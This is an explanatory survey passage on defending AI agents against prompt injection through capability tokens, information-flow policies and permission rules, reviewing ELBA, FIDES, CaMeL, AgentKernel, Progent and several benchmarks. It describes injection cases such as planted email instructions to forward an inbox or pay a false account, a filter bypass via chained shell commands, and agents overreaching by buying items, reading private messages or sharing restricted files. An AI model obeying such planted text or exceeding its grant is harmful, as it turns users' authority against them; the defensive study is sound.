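Like the compiler, a mail agent is a deputy that acts with its user's authority while reading text from strangers. If its send tool accepts plain-text addresses, any email can supply one. The harness can prevent emails from supplying new recipients by creating tokens for people the user has named and having the tool accept only those tokens. But the compiler's code fixed which token went with each output, whereas in an agent the model often chooses. If the agent holds tokens for both the manager and a colleague,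 instructions in an email can still lead it to pick the wrong one.

### Narrowing a file token

*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) applies capabilities to agents in ELBA, a library for the programming language Haskell. An ELBA agent acts by writing a short Haskell program. Haskell's types record what effects a program can have, such as reading a file or using the network, so the type checker can reject a program with forbidden effects before it runs. The model then receives the error and tries again.

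For file access, ELBA has a type called Path. A program cannot make a Path out of text. It has to start from one that it received, which it can narrow with the operator `//`:

```
summarise root = do
    notes <- readRIO (root // "notes.txt")
    writeRIO (root // "summary.txt") notes
```

Here `root` is a token for one directory, and `root // "notes.txt"` is a token for one file in it. A program that tries to read "/etc/passwd" directly fails type checking, because `readRIO` requires a Path and "/etc/passwd" is only text. The text after `//` could still lead outside that directory, for instance through a symbolic link (a file that redirects to another location). ELBA therefore works out the real location when the program runs and refuses anything outside the original token's directory.

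An agent can call a sub-agent and give it a narrower token, or no file access at all, but it cannot give the sub-agent a kind of access that the calling agent's own type forbids.

Zhou and colleagues prove that any property Haskell's types enforce for ordinary programs also holds for programs that contain agents. They model the language model as an arbitrary function that returns some program. Each call to an agent can then be replaced with ordinary code that obtains this program, checks it and runs it. Induction on how deeply agents call other agents shows that the replacement makes exactly the same tool calls as the original, so the types guarantee the same properties for both. The theorem requires the whole application to be written in the checked language, including the code that retries failed attempts. This rules out the kind of untracked retry loop that Garby and colleagues found around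 CaMeL.

The usual alternative is to compare the text of a shell command with a list of rules. Zhou and colleagues cite a March 2026 fault in which Claude Code checked only the first command in a chain against its list of forbidden commands. A file token avoids this problem because the system checks the file operation itself, however the program expresses it. The paper's attack tests covered ELBA's information-flow policies rather than the tokens, so the support for the tokens comes from this design and the proof.

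### When the host hands over too much

The first token comes from a function called `evalRIO`, which takes a directory name from the host program and runs the agent's code with a token for that directory. A host could write either of these lines:

```
evalRIO "/home/ana/project" task
evalRIO "/home/ana" task
```

Both lines pass the type checker, and the theorem covers both. With the second line, the agent can read Ana's tax returns, private letters and any passwords saved in her home directory. ELBA guarantees that the agent opens files only within authorised directories, and these files are all in one. An attacker who takes over the agent can collect them without forging a token or escaping the directory.

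The agent could narrow its token to the project folder before reading anything untrusted, but nothing requires it to. The host can narrow the token for it, which amounts to writing the first line.

The host also has to decide which operations to allow. The same Path lets a program read, write and list files, so a host that wants an agent only to read has to withhold the writing function. A narrow grant can also block files the agent needs. If the project uses a template from a neighbouring folder, the agent with the first line's token cannot open it. Granting the whole home directory prevents such failures, which is why a busy developer might do it.

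### Can a right spread?

Even if the host has checked every initial grant, it still has to determine who might obtain those rights later. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) asked in *Protection in Operating Systems* whether an algorithm could do this.

They used an access matrix like Anderson's, in which each cell holds one subject's rights over one object. Commands change the matrix by testing whether certain rights are present and, if they are, carrying out a fixed sequence of operations that enter or delete rights, or create or destroy subjects or objects. For example, a command might let the owner of a file give a friend the right to read it. A command "leaks" a right if it enters that right into a cell that did not contain it. A starting matrix is safe for a right if no sequence of commands can ever leak it.

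By this definition, an owner who deliberately shares a file has leaked a right. Harrison and colleagues therefore suggest removing "reliable" subjects, those the owner trusts not to pass the right on, from the matrix before checking for leaks. The check then shows whether anyone else could spread the right, but someone must decide beforehand who is reliable.

Their main theorem is that the general question is undecidable, so no algorithm can answer it correctly for every system and every starting matrix. The proof builds a protection system that imitates a Turing machine, an abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape:

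- Each subject stands for one cell of the tape, and ownership links put the cells in order.
- The rights a subject has over itself record the symbol in its cell. One further right marks the machine's position and current state.
- Each command carries out one step of the machine, creating a new subject when the machine needs more tape.

A chosen right leaks if and only if the machine reaches its final state. No algorithm can determine whether an arbitrary Turing machine will do that, so none can determine whether an arbitrary protection system will leak the right.

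This result does not rule out proving that a particular system is safe, as Harrison and colleagues pointed out. They also found two restricted classes of systems for which an algorithm can always decide whether a system is safe. Later researchers found more practical classes.

| Restriction | How hard the question becomes |
|---|---|
| Every command performs a single operation | Decidable, but NP-complete if the commands are part of the input, so no known algorithm is fast in every case |
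| No command creates subjects or objects | Decidable, but complete for polynomial space, which probably means exponential time |
| Take-grant model: a few fixed rules for taking rights from others or granting them | Decidable in time proportional to the size of the system |
| Graham–Denning scheme: owners control access to their objects | Decidable in time that grows with the cube of the input |

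The single-operation class is too restrictive for real systems, since even creating a file and recording its owner takes two operations. The take-grant model allows unlimited creation and is still easy to analyse, because its rules are fixed.

Thirty years later, Tripunitara and Li (2006), in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, found two errors in the original paper, one of which several textbooks had copied. The proof for single-operation commands ignored deletions, which can matter because deleting a right and entering it again counts as a leak under the paper's definition. The other error was in an argument about leaks to one particular object. They repaired both, and the main results stand. They also argued that it is more natural to ask whether a right can appear somewhere it was absent at the start, and showed that this question is undecidable too.

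Under either definition, "safe" describes how rights spread, not whether the starting distribution was sensible. For example, if the users and files are fixed and every user can already read every file, no one can gain a new read right, so the system is safe by Tripunitara and Li's preferred definition.

Agent designs in which delegation can only narrow a grant avoid the undecidable case. No sub-agent can have more rights than its parent, so the first grant limits the rights of every agent below it, and a reviewer can examine that grant instead of searching through sequences of commands. The grant does not limit where information goes. An agent with a token for a confidential file can read the file and send its contents to an agent without one, and preventing this requires information-flow labels.

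### The starting point of the seL4 proofs

seL4 is a small operating-system kernel that controls access through capabilities and has machine-checked proofs of its behaviour. Its access-control proofs establish that a component can modify only what a stated policy lets it modify, and cannot gain authority beyond that policy.

The proofs assume that each component's initial capabilities agree with the policy. They also place conditions on the policy, especially on channels through which one component could pass capabilities to another. Whoever configures the system has to make sure these assumptions hold and choose a policy worth enforcing.

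### Intersecting several grants

If one person's grant can be wrong, a system can require several people to agree. Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AgentKernel*, propose an operating layer for agents that combines permissions from three sources:

S_eff = S_dev ∩ S_ops ∩ S_ctx

The developer sets the maximum permissions the agent may ever have (S_dev), the operator grants some of them (S_ops), and the kernel restricts them further according to context (S_ctx). The agent can do only what all three allow. A cryptographically signed identity card records the agent's limit, so an operator cannot extend it undetected. A sub-agent's limit must fall within its parent's.

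Zou and colleagues contrast this with ordinary policy engines, which they say "fail open" when misconfigured. They mean that an overly generous policy silently grants too much access, and the system cannot detect the mistake because it has no authority other than the policy. They claim AgentKernel reverses this.

Consider the mail agent again, with an operator who has mistakenly allowed it to write to any address.

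| Developer's limit | Operator's grant | Limit from context | Where the agent can send |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company addresses | Any address | Any address | Company addresses |
| Any address | Any address | The manager | The manager |
| Any address | Any address | Any address | Any address |

Intersecting the three grants limits the effect of the operator's mistake if someone else set a tighter limit. But a developer who sells one mail agent to many customers may well allow it to write to any address, because some customers need to email clients. The operator may then accept that setting without much thought. The three grants give little protection if they all derive from the same generous default, and there is no earlier limit to correct the developer's.

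Other systems can fail open too, and a policy engine that refuses anything its rules don't mention will fail closed when someone forgets a rule. A policy engine can also require several sets of rules to agree, which gives the same intersection. AgentKernel adds the signature, which stops one party from widening a limit that another party set. This is useful when an agent moves between organisations that don't fully trust each other, but it doesn't ensure that the limit was well chosen.

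Intersection can also remove too much. AgentKernel applies it to skills, which are packaged abilities that an agent can combine. Taken literally, combining a skill that may only read mail with one that may only send it leaves

{read mail} ∩ {send mail} = ∅,

and the agent can do neither. Developers could avoid this by having every skill declare both permissions, but then the declarations would restrict very little.

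Zou and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees assume a correct policy. They leave open who should write an agent's limits and how to check a tool's declared permissions against its behaviour. Their threat model excludes bad decisions that comply with the policy, such as sending the summary to an unsuitable colleague whom the policy allows. They have not yet machine-checked their security properties or measured the system under realistic workloads, so only argument supports the claim about misconfiguration.

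### One recipient and one payload

*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) limits the damage from a bad grant differently. It describes a software layer that runs agents and checks their actions. An operation can go ahead only if the agent has a capability for the resource and the operation stays within the current task's ceiling, if the host has set one. The operation also needs enough budget and approval from a fixed policy or a person, but approval cannot make up for a missing capability.

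A separate check applies when data leaves the system. The host keeps a registry that lists each recipient and the highest sensitivity of data it may receive. For some sensitive data, the registry can require a person to approve a one-time release. The release is tied to the agent, the recipient, the exact content, the versions of the source files and a deadline. The agent cannot pass the release on.

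Suppose a personnel officer approves sending the redundancy summary to C. The release lets the agent send that exact text to C once. The agent cannot use it to send the summary to D, to send a changed version, or to send the same text to C again. A mistaken release therefore exposes one message, while a standing permission to email C could expose many. However, an instruction in a project email could alter the summary before the officer sees it, and the officer would then have to notice the change.

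Zhang tested the checks on 33 scripted tasks, each with a list of allowed and forbidden effects. The full system let through no forbidden effects and blocked no allowed ones, with each count out of 119 recorded attempts. When Zhang stopped the system from narrowing the rights of copied agents, one of 120 effects was unauthorised. Without the separation between agents' memories, two of 121 were. Narrowing and separation therefore each stopped something the other checks missed. With a simple wrapper around the tools instead, 20 of the 29 effects performed were unauthorised. The scripts fixed both the actions and the correct answers, so the tests measure enforcement, not whether a real host would write the right lists.

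These protections depend on the host getting many things right. By default, an unregistered recipient can still receive data of normal sensitivity. If someone labels the redundancy file as normal, the data-flow check lets the summary go to an unregistered address without anyone having to approve a release. The agent would still need permission to send, but the protection for confidential data would not apply. The system also cannot control what recipients do with data after delivery, or contain an authorised shell command that acts outside its checks.

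The task ceilings also show that this capability system can fail open, contrary to the claim that only policy engines do. In the current format, an empty list of permitted external effects blocks them all, but omitting the list adds no restriction. In records from the older format, even an empty list means no restriction. If a host omits the list, the ceiling does not apply and only the remaining checks can limit external effects.

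## Experiments that run the same agent with and without a policy

Scripted tests like Zhang's measure whether checks stop a fixed list of actions. When a language model chooses the actions, researchers can measure what a policy adds by running the same agent on the same tasks and attacks with and without its policy checks. The architecture stays the same, so apart from chance, any difference in results comes from the policy.

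Researchers have tested FIDES, CaMeL and ELBA with and without their policy checks. With the checks on, no attack succeeded by the researchers' own count, but the agents usually completed fewer of their users' tasks. With the checks off, the share of attacks that succeeded ranged from zero to about two in five, depending on the design, the model and the attack setup.

### The AgentDojo benchmark

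All three comparisons use AgentDojo, a benchmark that runs an agent in one of four simulated settings: an office workspace, travel booking, a bank account and the chat service Slack. Costa and colleagues describe 97 user tasks, such as booking a hotel if its rating is high enough, and 36 injection tasks, which are goals an attacker might have.

Each test plants the attacker's instructions in data that the agent reads while working on a user task. Pairing every user task with every injection task from the same setting gives 16 × 9 = 144 tests in banking and 21 × 5 = 105 in Slack. Small programs then check whether the agent achieved the user's goal, which measures utility, and whether it achieved the attacker's goal, which gives the attack success rate.

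AgentDojo has no labels for information-flow control, so anyone who tests an information-flow control design on it has to supply both the labels and the policy.

### FIDES with its checks off

Costa and colleagues compared three agents, all running OpenAI's GPT-4o, against an attacker who knew which tools the agent had. The basic agent passes every tool result to the model. FIDES hides untrusted results in variables, but its planning model can retrieve them. The strict variable-passing planner also hides them and never gives the planning model access to them.

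The table gives the number of successful injections after manual correction and the percentage of user tasks each agent completed when nobody was attacking it.

| Agent | Policy checks | Successful injections | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Off | 152 | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Basic | On | 0 | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES | Off | 21 | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 |
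| FIDES | On | 0 | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |
| Strict planner | Off | 0 | 47.5 | 43.0 | 57.4 | 38.1 |
| Strict planner | On | 0 | 48.0 | 44.0 | 56.3 | 35.2 |

With the checks off, hiding untrusted text reduced successful injections from 152 to 21. Tool Filter, a heuristic defence that asks the model before it starts to discard the tools it will not need, did about as well, with 20. The 21 injections against FIDES succeeded because its planning model could open a variable, read the injected instruction and act on it, and no check stopped the resulting tool call.

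With the checks on, the basic agent was as secure as FIDES, so the policy alone was enough against these attacks. FIDES's architecture let the agent complete more tasks under that policy. The basic agent's task completion in banking fell from 98.8% to 37.5% because one untrusted item in its conversation taints every later tool call. FIDES lost 12.5 points in banking, 4.5 in workspace, 9 in travel and 16.2 in Slack. Averaged over the four suites, FIDES with checks scored about 8 points higher on task completion than the basic agent with checks.

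The travel suite is the exception. The policy lets many travel tools run after the agent has read untrusted text, as long as nothing confidential leaks, so it did not reduce the basic agent's performance. FIDES did worse because GPT-4o often mishandled the variables. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES with checks rose from 41% to 68% in travel and also improved in the other three suites.

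With o1, however, turning on the checks lowered FIDES's score by 13 points in workspace, 22.6 in banking and 24.7 in Slack. Each drop was larger than with GPT-4o, the weaker model, probably because o1 can complete more of the tasks that the policy forbids.

The strict planner shows that an architecture can stop prompt injection without a policy. It allowed no successful injections even with the checks off, because the planning model never read the attacker's text. But it could do little that depended on the contents of a message or a web page.

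The strict planner's scores also overstate what it can do. Costa and colleagues classify every travel task as requiring a model to read untrusted text, so the strict planner should have completed almost none of them. With GPT-4o it scored 43%, partly because the model guessed, for instance by recommending a highly rated hotel without having seen any ratings. In other cases, AgentDojo's checks were incomplete or the correct response was to do nothing. With o1, the strict planner completed 2% of travel tasks.

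### What the zeros leave out

With the checks on, AgentDojo's own programs counted 3 successful injections against FIDES and 14 against the strict planner. Costa and colleagues inspected these and decided that none was a real success.

Some were scoring errors, in which AgentDojo counted a tool call that the agent attempted but the policy blocked. In other cases the policy allowed what the attacker wanted. One attack created a calendar event with no participants, which the policy permits because it leaks nothing. Another kind of attack only changed what the agent said, such as by making it tell the user that a particular place was gorgeous and worth a visit.

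These corrections are reasonable for a test of enforcement, but they make the result partly circular. If an attack counts only when it breaks the policy, a correctly enforced policy will always have zero successful attacks. Users may still not want strangers adding events to their calendars or choosing their holidays. Costa and colleagues note that a host could tighten the policy to block such cases, though requiring trusted text everywhere might greatly reduce utility.

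The payment policy tested with FIDES was also looser than the rule on consequential actions in the paper's theory. It required the decision to send money to be trusted, but ignored the labels on the arguments, including the account number. If the agent decided to pay a bill before opening it, the policy would let it copy the account number from an untrusted file. None of the benchmark's banking attacks succeeded against FIDES with this policy, but the policy does not rule out an attack that puts a false account number in the file.

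Costa and colleagues had marked every field that an AgentDojo attack targets as untrusted, so the policy inputs were also guaranteed to be correct. The zero therefore shows how the checks perform with correct labels, but doesn't measure how often an operator would label fields correctly.

Labels chosen this way can also be too coarse. If an attack used the body of any email, all email bodies were labeled untrusted, regardless of sender. In one workspace task, the user wanted a password reset link from their mailbox, and the agent failed to return the right one because it could not tell trusted senders from untrusted ones.

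### What "138 out of 141" counts in the CaMeL test

CaMeL's model writes its program before reading any untrusted data, so CaMeL should keep much of its resistance when its policy checks are off. Garby and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo's banking suite with two newer models, GPT-5.2 and Xiaomi's MiMo-v2.5, and ran every case three times.

The 144 pairs of tasks and attacks fall into two groups. In 97 pairs, the attack needs tool calls or file reads that a program for the user's task would never contain. If the user wants a summary of recent transactions, for example, the program has no payment step to redirect. In the other 47, the program the user needs could also serve the attacker.

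| Policy checks | Model | User tasks completed, no attack | Attacks resisted, program of no use to attacker | Attacks resisted, program useful to attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | GPT-5.2 | 32/48 | 98/99 | 141/141 |
| Off | MiMo-v2.5 | 34/48 | 240/241 | 138/141 |
| On | GPT-5.2 | 18/48 | 97/97 | 134/134 |
| On | MiMo-v2.5 | 18/48 | 216/216 | 141/141 |

The figure 138/141 counts the attacks that CaMeL resisted, so three succeeded. The 141 runs are three repetitions of the 47 pairs in which the program could have served the attacker.

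On this suite, CaMeL's architecture stopped nearly all attacks even without its policy checks. Across both models, 5 of 622 completed attack runs succeeded with the checks off, and none of 588 succeeded with them on. Turning the checks on also reduced completed user tasks by almost half, from 66 of 96 to 36 of 96.

The sample is too small to measure the policy's benefit precisely. Garby and colleagues calculate that even a perfect 141 out of 141 is compatible with a true resistance rate as low as 92.4%, because the runs cover only 47 different pairs. Their interval for 138 out of 141 is 88.9% to 99.6%, which overlaps heavily with the range for a perfect score. Many of the CaMeL runs also failed to finish, so one group has 99 results instead of 291.

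The individual failures are more informative than the rates. Two of the five successful attacks came from the group where the program should have been of no use to an attacker. In both, the user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The model wrote the program before reading the file, as the pattern requires, but it included a branch for each tool, so the file's author could choose which tools ran. With the policy checks on, the attack failed in every completed run.

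Garby and colleagues ran their own LLMbda agent on the same suite with three models, always with enforcement on. It resisted 1,294 of 1,296 attacks and completed 36 of 48 user tasks with GPT-5.2, twice as many as CaMeL with its checks on. But the two agents did not enforce the same rules, because the LLMbda agent implements only a subset of CaMeL's policies and its model may write endorsements.

Garby and colleagues removed the endorsements to test what they contributed. Completed tasks fell from 36 to 30 with Qwen3.7-plus and from 31 to 26 with MiMo-v2.5. Both models had already resisted every attack with endorsements allowed, so removing them did not measurably improve security. Garby and colleagues did not report results without endorsements for GPT-5.2, the only model with which attacks had succeeded.

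### When the model resists everything

Zhou and colleagues first tested ELBA and CaMeL on the Slack suite with four recent models (Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4). Every model resisted all 105 attacks in both systems, with and without a policy. Sixty of those attacks had succeeded against Costa and colleagues' basic GPT-4o agent.

A test in which both versions score 105 out of 105 cannot show what the policy contributes. Nor can it show what the architecture contributes, because a model that ignores the planted instructions might have done equally well in an agent with no protection. The attacks were fixed in advance, whereas a real attacker can keep revising an instruction until it works. Zhou and colleagues cite GPT-Red, an automated attacker built by OpenAI that consistently got past the defences of GPT-5.5.

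The policies had no visible benefit, but they reduced task completion. With Opus 4.7 and no attack, ELBA completed 18 of the 21 user tasks without its policy and 10 with it. CaMeL completed 15 without its policy and 5 with it.

Zhou and colleagues tested what happens when a model falls for an attack by forcing it to do so. ELBA reads outside data through sub-agents, which normally receive a task and the data to apply it to. The researchers changed the code so that when the data contained one of the benchmark's attacks, the sub-agent received the data without a task, leaving the attacker's text as its only instructions. They ran the 105 pairs seven times, for 735 runs in each condition.

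| Model | Injections resisted, no policy | Injections resisted, with policy | User tasks completed, no policy | User tasks completed, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 425 | 735 | 523 | 351 |
| Opus 4.8 | 460 | 735 | 557 | 312 |
| GPT-5.4 | 621 | 735 | 558 | 338 |
| Sonnet 5 | 540 | 735 | 494 | 294 |

With Opus 4.7, 310 of the 735 injections (42%) succeeded without the policy and none succeeded with it. The policy lowers a model's privileges to those of whatever source it has read, so a sub-agent that reads a stranger's message can do only what that stranger is allowed to do.

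This is the clearest evidence among these experiments that a policy can protect an agent whose model has failed. ELBA was the same program in both conditions, and without the policy its architecture let many of the attacks through. The researchers produced the compromise themselves, so the 42% is not an estimate of how often ELBA would fail in use. They also did not test wrong labels or badly written rules.

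The perfect scores again involve a manual correction. AgentDojo counted a visit to a fixed web address as a successful attack in 29 runs. Zhou and colleagues reviewed all 29 and found no security violation, because their policy deliberately allows visits that carry no sensitive data. The policy would also have blocked any privileged action the agent then took based on the page's content.

### When the user says to follow the document

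Both successful attacks on the LLMbda agent exploited the task mentioned earlier, in which the user asks for a payment described in a file whose contents the attacker has replaced.

Information-flow control cannot distinguish the honest version of this task from the attack. In both, the user makes the same request, the model writes the same program, and the account number comes from the same untrusted file. The labels are identical, so a rule based only on labels must allow both payments or block both, and the LLMbda agent's endorsement allowed both.

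FIDES, by contrast, treats the conversation as untrusted once its planning model reads the file, so its checks block actions such as scheduling a payment. Costa and colleagues count these blocked actions among the intended failures. According to Garby and colleagues, CaMeL's designers encountered the same payment, directed by a document, in their own tests and treated it as outside their threat model.

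Garby and colleagues regard these cases as the limit of what information-flow defences can do, since stopping the attack would require the agent to judge whether the text looked suspicious. A host could also compare the account number with the supplier's previous payments, or show the user the payee and amount before sending the payment. Either would help with ordinary bills, but a supplier's first bill would have no previous payment to match, and the user might not notice one wrong digit.

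The ambiguity comes from the request itself. A user who tells an agent to do what a document says gives the document's author some of the user's authority, and the policy has to specify how much.

### Two defences adapted to the shell

AgentDojo's agents choose from a fixed set of tools with named arguments. Many coding agents instead have a shell, a single tool that can run almost any command. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested such agents on 40 programming and administration tasks, with 56 attacks hidden in files, settings, program output and similar places. At each turn the agent writes one shell command, which runs in an isolated container.

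They adapted two existing defences to this setting. The first is based on Progent, which limits an agent's tool calls to the least privilege it needs. It breaks each shell command into parts and allows only those on a list derived from the user's task. The second omits CaMeL's interpreter but keeps its principle of deriving the policy from the user's request alone, and applies that policy as a fixed check on where a command sends or writes data.

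The experiment ran each of five models on the same 200 combinations of task and attack, without a defence and with each adaptation. Neither adaptation measurably reduced attack success. The attack success rate for GPT-4o-mini fell from 46.5% to 43.0% with each adaptation, a difference well within the range of chance. The only change too large to attribute to chance was an increase from 6.5% to 27.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the Progent adaptation.

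Nguyen and colleagues don't explain the increase, but in their main results they attribute this model's low attack rate to runs that ended at a spending limit. If that also happened here, the undefended figure of 6.5% may be too low to be a fair baseline.

The Progent adaptation also reduced the share of tasks completed, from 54.0% to 17.0% for GPT-4o-mini and from 71.5% to 25.5% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The CaMeL-style check reduced it less, to 31.5% for GPT-4o-mini and 64.5% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

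The kind of attack may explain part of this result. None of the 20 attacks in the comparison tried to steal data, which is where a check on destinations would help most. Several involved a small change to a project file, such as changing a package's version number. A programming task may need the same kind of edit, so a list broad enough for the task may also allow the attack.

The scoring method may explain more of it. A language model read the record of each run and counted the agent as compromised if the injected text had influenced its actions or decisions, so an agent that tries to carry out an attack but is stopped by the check can still count as compromised. AgentDojo had a similar flaw because it counted blocked tool calls as successes. Nguyen and colleagues report only this measure for the two adaptations, so their figures may understate how much harm the checks prevented. The scoring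 model was also unreliable. In a separate comparison, it missed 24 of 60 runs that human reviewers had judged to be compromised.

The same measure favours defences that change what the model decides. Training the two Meta-SecAlign Llama models to resist prompt injection reduced attack success from 25.8% to 11.5% in the smaller model and from 29.6% to 7.8% in the larger one. The training improved the models' behaviour, but the comparison does not show that training prevents more harm than a working check would.

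Nguyen and colleagues limit their conclusion to their own shell-level versions of Progent and CaMeL, but it is still a useful warning for anyone who wants to apply a published result to their own system. FIDES, CaMeL and ELBA were all tested with tools whose purpose and arguments were available to the policy. When one tool accepts any command, the check must first determine what the command will do.

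The harness also affects the results. Nguyen and colleagues reran 456 cases in which an attack had succeeded in their simple shell harness, this time in Claude Code and Codex CLI, two commercial coding agents, with the same model, task and attack. The attack succeeded again in only 102. Some of the drop is probably chance, because they had selected cases in which the attack had already worked.

### Violations that the check cannot see

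An agent can also break a rule when nobody is attacking it. Wu and Gong (2026), in *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, study requests that look reasonable to the user and the model but violate company policy because of a fact the model cannot access.

In one of their examples, a user asks an agent to share the onboarding folder with a new engineer. The folder contains a handbook, a computer setup guide and a "Team Reference Sheet", a staffing document that only personnel staff and managers may read. The personnel department has put the sheet there temporarily. Its name reveals none of this, so the agent shares all three files.

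Wu and Gong built a benchmark, PhantomPolicy, with 60 risky cases like this one and 60 safe ones. They removed every sign of policy from the file names, contact details and tool results. Five models from OpenAI and Anthropic each violated policy in 54 to 59 of the 60 risky cases.

The high rate is partly a result of the benchmark's design. The models lacked the facts they needed and were instructed to be proactive and not to ask unnecessary questions. A more cautious prompt might have led some to check with the user. The benchmark tests what happens when an agent acts without these facts, but does not measure how often such cases arise at work.

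Adding the company's general rules to the prompt reduced violations in the risky cases from 286 of 300 to 122 of 300, even without facts about particular files or people. The effect varied widely between models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still committed 15 violations in 60 cases, and GPT-5.4 nano committed 51.

Wu and Gong then applied two checks to the runs recorded without those rules. Human reviewers had found violations in 304 of the runs, including 18 from cases that were meant to be safe. One check looked for patterns in the visible text, such as sums of money or the word "salary". It caught 122 of the 304 violations. The other, called Sentinel, could also use a company model that recorded who people were, what each document was for and who was allowed to read it. It caught 267. Each check raised five false alarms.

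Before an action takes effect, Sentinel adds the action's consequences to a temporary copy of the company model and tests the result against seven rules. Suppose an agent reads a document meant for partners, then reads an internal financial report, and prepares a summary for an outside partner. Reading either document is allowed. When the agent tries to send the summary, Sentinel adds a link from the financial report to the partner, finds that this breaks a rule, and blocks the message. FIDES could also block the message if the report is labeled correctly.

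Both checks judged the same recorded behaviour, so the difference between 122 and 267 comes from the checks, and mostly from the facts available to them. A stricter rule about recipients would not have supplied those facts. The company in PhantomPolicy has three contacts called John Chen: an inactive outside lawyer, an active one, and an internal legal manager. Policy C allows only recipients the user has named, but if a user asks the mail agent to write to John Chen, that rule does not identify which one the user meant.

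Sentinel had a complete model of the company, the same one Wu and Gong used to define the violations. Its policy inputs were therefore correct by construction, as the FIDES labels were. A real deployment would lack this advantage, because a company's facts are spread over personnel records, document systems and old conversations, and some will be missing or out of date.

Even with complete facts, Sentinel missed 37 violations. Wu and Gong attribute 24 of these to rules that did not cover every situation, such as sharing only some of the files in a folder. The other 13 occurred in cases designed to be safe, where the models did something the rule writers had not anticipated.

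## Studies of who writes the policy

Researchers wrote the policies for the FIDES, CaMeL and ELBA experiments, and they knew which tasks and attacks the benchmark contained. In deployment, an administrator, the person using the agent, or a language model may write the policy.

In a controlled comparison, ordinary users who set standing rules for an agent blocked fewer unrequested actions than users who had to approve each action separately. Language models can write rules that almost always compile, but the rules may permit more or less than the requester intended.

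### Rules that users set in advance

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 US residents who did not work in the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through the same scripted day of 18 actions, which involved email, a calendar and a trip to the airport. Eleven actions were necessary for the day's stated goals, and the other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the user had asked for. For example, the assistant tried to buy a $25 lounge pass, read private messages, and post publicly that the user was travelling.

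Yan compared three ways of giving permission:

- **Approving each action.** The participant allowed or denied all 18.
- **Automated review.** A model had sorted the actions beforehand. It let eight run and sent ten to the participant, including all seven overreach actions.
- **Own rules.** Before the day began, the participant chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five harmless actions fell outside the categories and ran automatically.

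| | Approving each action | Automated review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach prompts approved | 96 of 238 | 142 of 308 | 133 of 199 |
| Prompts per participant | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent, including setting rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

After adjustment for the particular actions and their order, people with their own rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who approved each action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). They blocked 14.5 points less than people with automated review (3.2 to 25.8), but this difference was not statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. All three groups allowed most of the necessary actions.

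Participants left most decisions until an action came up, choosing "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. The software applied every rule correctly, but 148 of the 245 overreach actions that the 35 participants faced still ran. "Never" rules blocked 31 of the 245 and "allow" rules let 15 run. The software asked participants about the other 199, and they explicitly approved 133.

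The weaker protection came mostly from how people answered the prompts. If they had approved the 199 prompts at the same 40.3% rate as the group asked to approve each action, about 80 actions would have run instead of 133. Their group would then have blocked about 61% of its overreach, close to the other group's 59.6%.

Yan's experiment cannot show why people with their own rules approved more. The three designs differ in when people decide, how many actions one decision covers and which prompts appear, so the effect of writing one's own rules cannot be isolated. Tiredness is not an obvious explanation, because these people answered fewer prompts than those who approved everything. Selection explains some of the higher approval rate per prompt. Anyone who chose "never" for private information did not see the request to read messages, and these were probably the people most likely to refuse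 it. But selection cannot explain the lower share of overreach blocked overall, because that figure includes the automatic refusals.

Yan also recruited extra people for the own-rules group after the initial random assignment, to bring the group sizes closer. In the initial sample, which had only 16 people in that group, the gaps were larger, at 25.0 and 19.0 points.

Some of these approvals may have been reasonable. A user may welcome an action they did not request, and 30 of the 34 people who were asked to approve each action let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight. People may also have been more relaxed because they could not lose real money or privacy in the simulation.

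The choices about private information show why it is hard to commit to a rule. Both actions in that category were overreach, so "never" would have blocked them without hindering the task. Yet 23 of 35 participants chose "ask" and only 10 chose "never". They did not know which requests were coming, and "never" would also have blocked any useful ones.

A working version of this design would also need a way to determine each tool's category. Yan assigned the categories by hand for the user study, and separately tested a model that classified tools from their names and descriptions. Under a simulated "never" rule, the model's mistakes would have let through 14% of the tools that the rule should have stopped, so even a user's firm decision depends on correct categories.

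### Progent's rules for tools and arguments

In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes narrower rules for each task. Progent sits between an agent and its tools and checks every tool call against a list of rules. Each rule names a tool and can set conditions on its arguments. Progent blocks any call that matches no "allow" rule.

In their main example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice with the subject "TODOs for the week". From this request alone, the model can tell only that the agent must find the email, so the first policy permits one specific search. The email turns out to ask for a summary of recent emails, posted to the user's Slack account. The model proposes adding tools for reading mail, looking up the Slack account and posting a message. When the lookup returns the account name "alice", the model narrows the posting rule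 to that recipient. The policy then amounts to:

```
search_emails:   sender is alice@gmail.com,
                 subject is "TODOs for the week"
read_emails:     the 20 most recent
get_slack_info:  any call
send_slack_msg:  recipient is alice, any text
```

One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. If the agent obeys, Progent blocks the call because no rule allows sending email. The instruction might also fool the model that updates the policy, so Progent applies a narrower policy automatically but requires approval for one that permits new calls. A solver, rather than a language model, determines which kind of change the model has proposed.

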